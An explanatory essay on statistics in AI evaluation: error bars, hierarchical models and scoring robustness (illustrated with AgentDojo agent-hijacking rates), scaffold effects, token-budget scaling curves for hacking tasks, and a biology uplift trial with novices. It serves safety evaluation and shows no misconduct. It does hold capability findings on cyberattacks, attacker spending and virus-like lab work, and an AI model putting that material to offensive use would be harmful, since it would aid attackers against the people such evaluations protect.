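Two runs of the same model under the same protocol will rarely give exactly the same score, so before explaining a conflict between results, evaluators should check that the difference is larger than run-to-run variation. This check requires an estimate of uncertainty, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting none as still the status quo in AI evaluation.

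The basic tool is the standard error, which estimates how far a score is likely to be from the score on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from that larger supply. If a model passes a share s of n independent tasks, then

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Suppose that run A solves 40 of 100 tasks and run B solves 52 of the same 100. The standard errors are about 4.9 and 5.0 points. If the runs had used separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7.0 points, and the 12-point gap would be about 1.7 standard errors. The usual cut-off is 1.96, which noise alone would exceed 5% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped here would say the difference might be chance.

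But the runs used the same tasks, so a more sensitive comparison is possible. Suppose both runs solved 36 of the tasks. Then A alone solved 4, B alone solved 16, and neither solved the other 44. The 80 tasks with the same result in both runs don't show which run is better. Of the 20 tasks that only one run solved, B solved 16.

If the two set-ups were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A split of 16 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, happens in about 1.2% of sets of 20 tosses, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

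Miller's version of the paired comparison subtracts one run's score from the other's on every task and takes the standard error of those 100 differences. The standard error here is about 4.3 points, so the gap is 2.8 standard errors and its 95% interval is roughly 4 to 20 points.

Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both runs. If difficulty were unrelated, their scores would give only about 21 solved tasks in common. One run would then have solved 31 tasks that the other failed, against 19 the other way, and the gap would be back at 1.7 standard errors. Nobody can do the paired calculation from "40%" and "52%" alone, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results task by task.

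*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the uncertainty intervals around the two scores don't overlap, which is too strict for this situation. The 95% intervals in the example overlap (roughly 30 to 50 and 42 to 62), so the rule would miss a difference that the paired test finds.

#### Related tasks and repeated attempts

All these calculations can also make a result look too certain, because they assume the tasks are independent. A reading test may have many questions about one passage, and a cyber test may have many tasks on one network. A model that misinterprets the passage or the network will get several of those questions or tasks wrong.

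Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly scores within a group move together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 under the ordinary formula.

The conclusion of the worked example might not hold for this reason. B's 16 extra successes might all have come from four simulated networks, and A's four from one other network. If tasks on the same network always succeed or fail together, the tally is four networks to one. A split at least that lopsided happens by chance more than a third of the time.

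Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks don't make 1,000 independent observations, so an evaluator should average the attempts within each task first. In one of Miller's examples, where task difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. Unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

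Small tests can also miss real differences. Miller calculates that, under one set of plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Under somewhat different assumptions, the smallest gap that a test with 198 questions and one answer to each could detect that reliably is 13.2 points. Many agent tests have fewer than 100 tasks, so a result of "no significant difference" from two such tests is weak evidence that the results agree.

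#### Hierarchical models

Real evaluations often have several of these complications at once. There may be many attempts per task, many tasks per family, and a few models that were too expensive to run often. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, handle this with hierarchical models, which estimate effects at all of these levels together. For a pass/fail test, such a model might look like this:

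log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + model + scaffold + task family + task

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. The model assumes that the effects of individual tasks come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's spread from the data. It does the same for task families.

The resulting estimate falls between a group's own score and the overall average. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks overall but three of the four tasks in one family, and the true success rates of families typically vary by about 15 points. A simple hierarchical estimate for that family is about 50%, because four tasks aren't much evidence. If the model had solved 75 of 100 tasks in the family, the estimate would be about 72%. This keeps an evaluator from reporting an unusual strength based on three successes that may have been luck.

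These models also help when two teams used only partly overlapping tasks. The shared tasks allow the two runs to be compared directly, and the model can then adjust for one team's remaining tasks being harder. How well this works depends on how many tasks the teams share.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used HiBayES to check whether stopping a test early would have changed the conclusions. It first made paired, item-by-item comparisons of the full and shortened runs, then pooled them in a hierarchical model to help settle those still undecided.

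### When pooling misleads

Pooling two results makes sense if they differ only by chance. If two teams ran the same checkpoint under the same protocol, combining their data gives a better estimate than either team has alone.

Averaging results makes no sense if the runs measured different things. The average of Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% is 81.3%, which doesn't estimate how Astra performs with either harness. Collecting more data wouldn't help. It would shrink the standard error and make the evaluator very confident in a number that depends mostly on how many runs came from each harness.

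A hierarchical model doesn't automatically prevent this. It can estimate the gap between the harnesses only if the analyst includes a term for the scaffold; otherwise it treats a known difference in protocol as noise. Even with that term, the formula above assumes that a scaffold helps every AI model equally (on its log scale), so it also needs an interaction term for particular combinations of AI model and scaffold.

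A statistical test is not enough to decide whether to pool two results, because small runs under very different protocols may not differ significantly. Evaluators also have to compare the protocols, and should rule out a broken tool or a leaked answer before treating either score as a measurement.

### Conclusions that hold under every scoring method

Sometimes the runs are identical and only the scoring is disputed. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) proposes keeping only the conclusions that hold under every scoring method reviewers consider admissible.

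Their main example is AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent, so lower scores are better. Under the published calculation, the attack success rate was 20.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented calculation, which counts different cases, the rates were 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The order reversed even though nobody had rerun either model. Claude 3.5 had by far the lowest rate both times, at 1.1% and 1.3%.

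Qin and Tong formalise this with a set of answers. D is the saved evidence, F is the family of admissible scoring methods, V(f; D) is the result of applying method f to the evidence, and q is a question such as "which model came first?" Then

I = {q(V(f; D)) : f in F}

If the set I contains only one answer, the conclusion holds. In AgentDojo, "Claude came first" holds under all five methods considered, but "Gemini beat GPT-4o-mini" doesn't. The proposal therefore preserves more information than a verdict of "robust" or "not robust". It also avoids pooling figures such as 20.8% and 32.0%, which are calculated with different denominators.

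The difficulty is deciding which methods belong in F. Adding a method can only remove conclusions, so people can try to eliminate a ranking they dislike by adding methods, or protect one they like by keeping the list short. Qin and Tong require every method to address the same claim and to have stated rules for things like missing data and ties. They keep disputed methods in a separate, wider family and exclude broken ones altogether.

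The choice of which methods to admit can change the rankings. On three benchmarks they picked for close study, 13 of the 15 pairwise rankings that held in the main family also held in the wider one. But when they tried 25 methods on one of the three, the search benchmark BEIR, the winner varied and no pairwise ranking held under all of them. They treated the 25 as an exploratory check and didn't admit them all. An evaluator should probably choose the methods before seeing the results, for the same reason that METR separates its development tasks from its test tasks.

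Most published results don't contain enough information for this check. Qin and Tong could re-analyse the original claims of only 14 of 124 evaluations from a large public collection. The others lacked data such as the original outputs or the decisions of an AI judge. Running the model again wouldn't solve this, because a new run can't show whether the original conclusion followed from the original evidence.

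The proposal also covers only disagreements about scoring. A conclusion may hold under every scoring method and still come from a lucky sample or an unusual scaffold.

### Three scaffolds and five models

The fixed-protocol view works best if the choice of protocol doesn't change which model scores highest. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* by running five models with each of three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The test used 139 questions, 53 at the easier Level 1 and 86 at Level 2, with three attempts per question for each combination of model and scaffold. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data.

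The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between thinking and acting in one loop. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among a planner that breaks up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces, and a rater that reviews progress. Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

The scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, that was true at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the most capable of them, had the largest gap.

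To check whether the differences between models were due to chance, Starace fitted a hierarchical model with a separate effect for each question. Adding interactions between scaffold and model improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). Starace also notes that the pooled result mostly reflects Level 2, which had more questions and larger gaps, so it obscures the different pattern at Level 1.

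The best scaffold depended on the model's developer. At Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater beat ReAct by 19 points for Claude Haiku, 22 for Claude Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Its advantage was only 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, scoring 86%, compared with 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

Fixing the scaffold does not make a comparison neutral, because the choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. Gemini beats Opus by about 69% to 56% with ReAct at Level 2, but Opus beats Gemini by 84% to 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

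The reversal is uncertain, though. A fault in the software connecting to Anthropic's models ended some runs early, and the Opus figures exclude those runs. If they count as failures, the scaffold gap for Opus falls from 28 points to 14, and Gemini is ahead with both scaffolds. The excluded runs may also have involved unusually hard or easy questions.

The study has other weaknesses. ReAct had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so its results mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, though most people would turn them on for hard tasks. Only two models came from outside Anthropic, each from a different company, so "model family" describes the pattern more than it explains it.

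However, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models stable. Large leads under a fixed protocol will therefore often hold when the scaffold changes, but a lead of a few points may not. Starace advises running at least one alternative scaffold, which is a small burden compared with the consequences of acting on the wrong ranking. If every model runs with both scaffolds, evaluators can compare models under the same scaffold and still see each model's best score.

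## The view that capability should be reported as a curve over computing budget

A fixed protocol has to include a token budget, and no single budget suits every model and task. If one evaluator stops each run at 2.5 million tokens and another at 50 million, they may publish very different scores for the same model with the same scaffold. Both scores are valid, because they are two points on the same curve, which shows how the score rises as the model gets more tokens.

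AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) makes the most detailed case for publishing the whole curve. In a table of scores, a run that hits its budget looks the same as a run where the model was hopelessly stuck. Long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

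### How AISI built its curves

Most of the evidence comes from AISI's own researchers. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The tests were FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench 2.0 (tasks done by typing commands into a computer) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors). They also reused AISI's data, covering a partly different set of models, from two hacking tests: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

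Each model attempted every task five times, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. On the main benchmarks, they were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults.

A model can't use a budget like that if it runs out of memory or has to stop at its first answer. So the software used compaction whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, and it let models submit up to 999 answers per run. To keep them from repeatedly submitting the same answer, a second AI model compared the submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row meant the same thing.

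On the five main benchmarks, each model did ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. A run with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer, while a run without it continued until the model ran out of tokens or started repeating itself. Every run in the hacking tests had feedback.

### The success curve and its slope

For run i, let s be the best score the run achieved and κ the number of tokens it had used when it first got that score. The curve for the run is

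S_i(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve for a benchmark is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. Suppose a model runs a task five times and succeeds in three runs, after 2 million, 6 million and 20 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 6 million and 60% at 20 million. An evaluator who capped runs at 5 million tokens would report 20%, and one who capped them at 10 million would report 40%.

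This curve can never go down, because a run keeps its credit once it has succeeded. The score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on the score with a larger budget under the same protocol. Whether the bound is close to the real limit depends on how steep the curve still is when the test stops. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the score at a given budget. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, converts it to points per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 57% at 5 million tokens to 60% at a cap of 10 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase. A model with that slope would very likely have scored above 60% if the test had continued past the cap.

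McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau, so a few late successes are enough for a curve to count as "still rising". Five runs at each of 71 hacking tasks make 355 runs, and if only two of them first succeed during the last doubling of the computing budget, the slope is 1.9. The size of the slope is therefore much more informative than the label "still rising".

A subtler problem is that the result 1 million tokens into a 10-million-token run may differ from the result of a run limited to 1 million tokens. People plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and models might too. METR (2026) therefore recommends telling models their budget and scoring rule, but adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

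### Where larger budgets helped

The table shows how much the scores rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest that AISI tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
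| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Humanity's Last Exam gained about as much as FrontierMath, and HealthBench about as little as SWE-Bench Pro. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by only about a third. Relative to that increase, its curve was nearly as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. Extrapolating much further from such a short range would be risky, though.

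On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On the capture-the-flag suite, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably because the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was stuck early in the attack and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of it.

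McFadyen and colleagues also looked at why newer models score higher with large budgets. A newer model could solve tasks that older ones never solve, solve the same tasks more consistently, or solve them with fewer tokens. The clearest improvement was in the number of tasks solved at all, which rose with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis. Consistency improved on five benchmarks, and newer models saved tokens on only four. A test with a small budget stops early, so it mostly measures the saving in tokens, which is the least dependable of the three improvements.

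AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Two figures for software tasks

AISI's blog post reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points from the same data because the paper measures from the top of the range that other evaluators use. By that point, at 7.3 million or 16 million tokens, the models had already made most of the gains reported in the blog post.

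The lower starting point is arguably more realistic for TerminalBench. Its public leaderboard limits tasks by time, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their models would use within those limits. Their figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. But the median limit is 15 minutes, and the shortest, 10 minutes, corresponds to only about 1 million tokens. So the public limit for a typical task is much closer to the blog post's starting point.

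AISI doesn't specify whether "25%" means percentage points or a quarter more than the starting score. On both benchmarks, a single run at the largest budget succeeded about two thirds of the time, so the starting score would have been around 41% on the first reading and 53% on the second.

A reader who saw only one of these figures could conclude that budgets matter a great deal for software tasks or that they hardly matter, depending on the figure. The curve would have shown both results and the budget at which the gains stopped.

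### Hacking tasks and time horizons

The hacking results are the strongest evidence for testing with large budgets. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six that would have seemed beyond any model's ability in a 10-million-token test.

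Tasks that take people longer also tended to need more tokens, with token use growing roughly in proportion to human time or somewhat more slowly. AISI found this by comparing the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person needs, for 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend, and AISI hasn't tested it outside software and hacking.

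A small budget therefore especially distorts time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens this horizon at the current frontier from about 2 hours to about 14.

The larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the small budget, they would double about every 2.9 months with the large one. Two analysts could disagree about the pace of AI progress because they chose different budgets.

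The direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is longer than any task AISI tested. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. In July, AISI produced an estimate by using a penalised statistical fit, which usually keeps estimates from becoming extreme but makes the result depend partly on the penalty.

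The 2-hour figure is also odd because, in the May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks every time under the same cap. Each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours, and a model with a 2-hour horizon should fail such tasks fairly often. Perhaps failures on shorter tasks pulled the estimate down, or the figure comes from the fitted trend instead of the best model. Or AISI may have taken the 2.5-million-token point from longer runs in July, which isn't quite the same as stopping the model at that point.

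### How AISI's doubling time changed

AISI's estimates of the pace of progress have changed quickly even without larger budgets. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested then substantially exceeded both trends.

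Token budgets don't explain this last surprise, because both models beat the February trend under the same token cap AISI used to calculate it. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 shows no newer estimate.

The February figure didn't depend much on any one model, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months when a single model was left out. The tasks are a bigger weakness, because only six take eight hours or more and few people have been timed on those. Across the whole suite, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

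AISI knows that its cap of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do, but keeps it so that new results stay comparable with old ones, which is also the reason for using a fixed protocol. If AISI published a curve, the score at 2.5 million tokens could continue the old trend, and the scores at larger budgets would show what models can do with more tokens.

### One long run or several short ones

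A budget of 10 million tokens allows one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's largest budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten shorter runs solved it. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (where "solved" meant beating the median score). On the other three benchmarks, it added 3 to 6 points.

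Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if the budget is large enough. Ten runs began to outperform a single run at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. A model can answer an exam question quickly and try again, but if ten runs split the tokens needed to fix a large piece of software, none of them has enough to finish.

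Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain this by looking at individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs for a particular task falls in a fairly narrow range. If a task always takes between 15 million and 25 million tokens, ten runs of 2 million tokens will all fail, although they use 20 million in total. The formula for pass@k can't correct for this, because extra attempts don't help when each short run has no chance of success.

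Their analysis also explains why curves for whole benchmarks look smooth. On a single task, the success rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply once the budget reaches the range the model needs. That range differs across the many tasks in a benchmark, so the overall success rate rises steadily as the budget grows.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, at large enough budgets, agents gained less from continuing a run than from starting again independently. The best use of a very large budget is probably several long runs, with the length chosen separately for each kind of task.

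### Curves that flatten for the wrong reason

A flat curve may mean that a model has reached its limit, but the protocol can also flatten it. On HealthBench, AISI allowed 10 million tokens per run, but without feedback every run ended before using them up because the model kept submitting the same answer. The flat curve therefore shows that these models soon ran out of different answers when they had no tools, not that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning are useless. A scaffold that let them search the medical literature might produce a different curve.

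On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens, so the budget did limit the models. Evaluators who report a plateau should also report why the runs ended, since this is easy to record.

Limits on turns or time can flatten a curve in the same way, and so can poor handling of a long conversation. A curve also flattens when a model has solved every task, and it then measures the difficulty of the suite and reveals little about the model. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks every time under the 2.5-million-token cap, and the sixth every time without the cap.

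MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off as the computing budget increased in every release period it examined, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. A budget large enough to reach the plateau for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks.

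### Feedback that users don't have

The success curve counts a run as successful once it produces a correct answer, even if no one could have recognised that answer as correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 15.5 points when the software told models whether they were right, and 8.3 when it didn't. Only the smaller gain is relevant to someone who can't check the answers, and even that overstates the benefit to them, because the curve counts a run's best answer rather than its last.

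Choosing between answers is a separate skill, and more tokens don't necessarily help with it. METR cites research by Brown and colleagues in which, when no program could check the result, the usual methods of choosing, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, an AI model picked out good answers well enough to recover, on some benchmarks, much of what a run loses when only its first or last answer counts.

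Among the other tests, feedback clearly improved the final success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. Programmers can also run their code to see if it works, so a curve with feedback is fairly realistic for them, as it is for hackers.

### Conflicts that have nothing to do with budget

AISI is right that plotting both results on the same curve resolves many disagreements, but this works only if the rest of the protocol matches. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one and cost less to run, so budget can't explain the gap. Each harness has its own curve, and the model might never have reached the same score with the Standard harness, even with more spending.

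Two models' curves can also cross, so that one model does better with a small budget and the other with a large one. The curves show the budget at which the order changes, which a single score for each model can't do.

It is often too late to draw a curve for older results. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. If two of those 42 disagree, readers can't tell from the published information whether the models had different token budgets.

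### The price of a curve

AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The upper part of a curve therefore takes far more tokens to measure than the lower part. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

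AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the same prices, a run of 1.25 billion tokens could cost up to $1,500, and five runs on each of 71 tasks could cost more than $500,000. That is affordable for a large AI company but not for most outside evaluators, who would also need time for the runs to finish.

One way to choose a budget is to minimize Irregular's cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $5 each and one succeeds, the cost per success is $50. If a larger budget raises the cost to $20 per run and five of the ten succeed, the cost per success drops to $40. It eventually rises again as the budget grows, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for solving many tasks cheaply. It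 is a poor guide to what an attacker could do if they needed only one success against a valuable target and would gladly pay a hundred times as much.

AISI has also released a program called optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing much. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that optstop cut between 57% and 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks without changing the results, and that it requires more data when a model's success rate seems to be below 1%. The program reduces the number of runs but not their length, so each run of a task that needs 50 million tokens still uses that many.

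Predicting results at large computing budgets from results at small ones would save much more computation. Jorgensen and colleagues' test allowed five runs at each of 107 tasks and 50 million tokens per run, a total of nearly 27 billion tokens. They could already distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, and those tasks usually matter most in a safety test.

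### Whose budget?

When a curve levels off at a modest computing budget, METR considers a single score good enough. When it keeps rising, evaluators can report the slope or the budget a model needs to reach a chosen score. The required budget is easy to understand, but it is undefined for a model that never reaches that score.

Evaluators making decisions about misuse can read the curve at the budget of the attacker they are worried about. A lecture at Stanford (2026) pointed out that safety tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), Brown called for companies to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-end spending.

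No evaluator has measured performance at anything close to a $10 million budget. Going from $100 to $10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, or five tenfold steps. In AISI's example, the success rate rises by about 18 percentage points per tenfold step, so a model that starts at 30% would pass 100% after four steps. The line must therefore bend at some point, but the data don't show where. This makes the curve most reliable for attackers who can spend about as much as the evaluators did.

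The same point on the curve also gets cheaper to reach as token prices fall. If the price drops by 90%, somebody with $60 can buy 500 million tokens instead of 50 million. The model hasn't changed, but evaluators now have to look further along the curve to see what that person could do with it.

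## The view that evidence from real work and trials should outweigh benchmarks

A curve over token budgets still describes a model working alone on tasks that a program can mark. Safety decisions usually concern what people and organisations could do with the model that they couldn't do without it. Some researchers would therefore give benchmark results less weight when they conflict with a trial or with records of real work.

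Their main argument is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, because evaluators can mark thousands of attempts at them cheaply. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Developers also find it easier to train models on work with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, so benchmarks tend to cover what models do best.

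METR has acknowledged much of this about its own time-horizon tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit the model's resources or penalize its mistakes. A model can usually fix a faulty program and try again, whereas a novice who contaminates a dish of cells may lose a week's work.

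Witkin concludes that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since a model that can finish a long programming task has a useful skill even if the task was artificial. But the list is a good reason to expect benchmark scores to overstate how much models help with messier work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

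In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do risky kinds of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab.

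Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent marker, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

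The main outcome, which the researchers chose before the trial, was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, at 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without. The AI group also finished it about six days earlier on average.

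### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which is too few to conclude from the main result that AI didn't help.

The important quantity is the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case about 75 people in each group would give the trial 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, and the tasks were harder than even they expected.

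With a starting rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12.4%:

odds without AI = 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.07

success rate with doubled odds = 0.14 / 1.14 ≈ 12.4%

So even if the models had nearly doubled the share of novices who finished, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect almost two-thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 300 people in each group by the usual formula, about four times as many as took part.

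The uncertainty is just as clear from the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The trial's estimate was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is better evidence than nine successes, because far more people completed at least one task. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval still includes no effect.

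The trial therefore neither establishes an uplift nor rules one out. But it makes a very large average effect unlikely, at least for these novices and models. A tenfold increase per task would be far outside the interval.

The results for intermediate steps are more favourable to the AI models. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Counting only finished projects misses this help. Someone who gets two steps further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, or might get stuck at the next step for good.

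### Unskilled users and newer models

Supporters of thorough elicitation can reply that the trial measured how well novices use AI as much as what AI can do. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick-looking cells could be very useful to a model. Some participants hardly used the models. If METR had tested a model this way, it would have counted many of the failures as spurious.

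However, the people who used AI more didn't do better on cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. In the DNA task, the models also often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group sent in its first request sooner but was no more likely to request the right things. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. That makes sense for a skill like handling cells without contaminating them, which is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

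Whether the participants' lack of skill is a flaw in the trial depends on whom the decision concerns. If it concerns ordinary novices, their clumsy prompts are part of what the trial should measure, but the trial's figure is probably too low for people who have practised with AI for a year.

Expert red-teamers can judge a newer model to be much more worrying without contradicting the trial. Experts know which questions to ask and can recognise wrong answers, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason AI seems to help trained scientists more than it helped their novices. If a virologist finds that a 2026 model gives excellent advice on a step where the 2025 models failed, that is good evidence that the newer model is better and that a trained biologist could benefit from it. It is weaker evidence that a novice could benefit, because a novice may not know the step exists.

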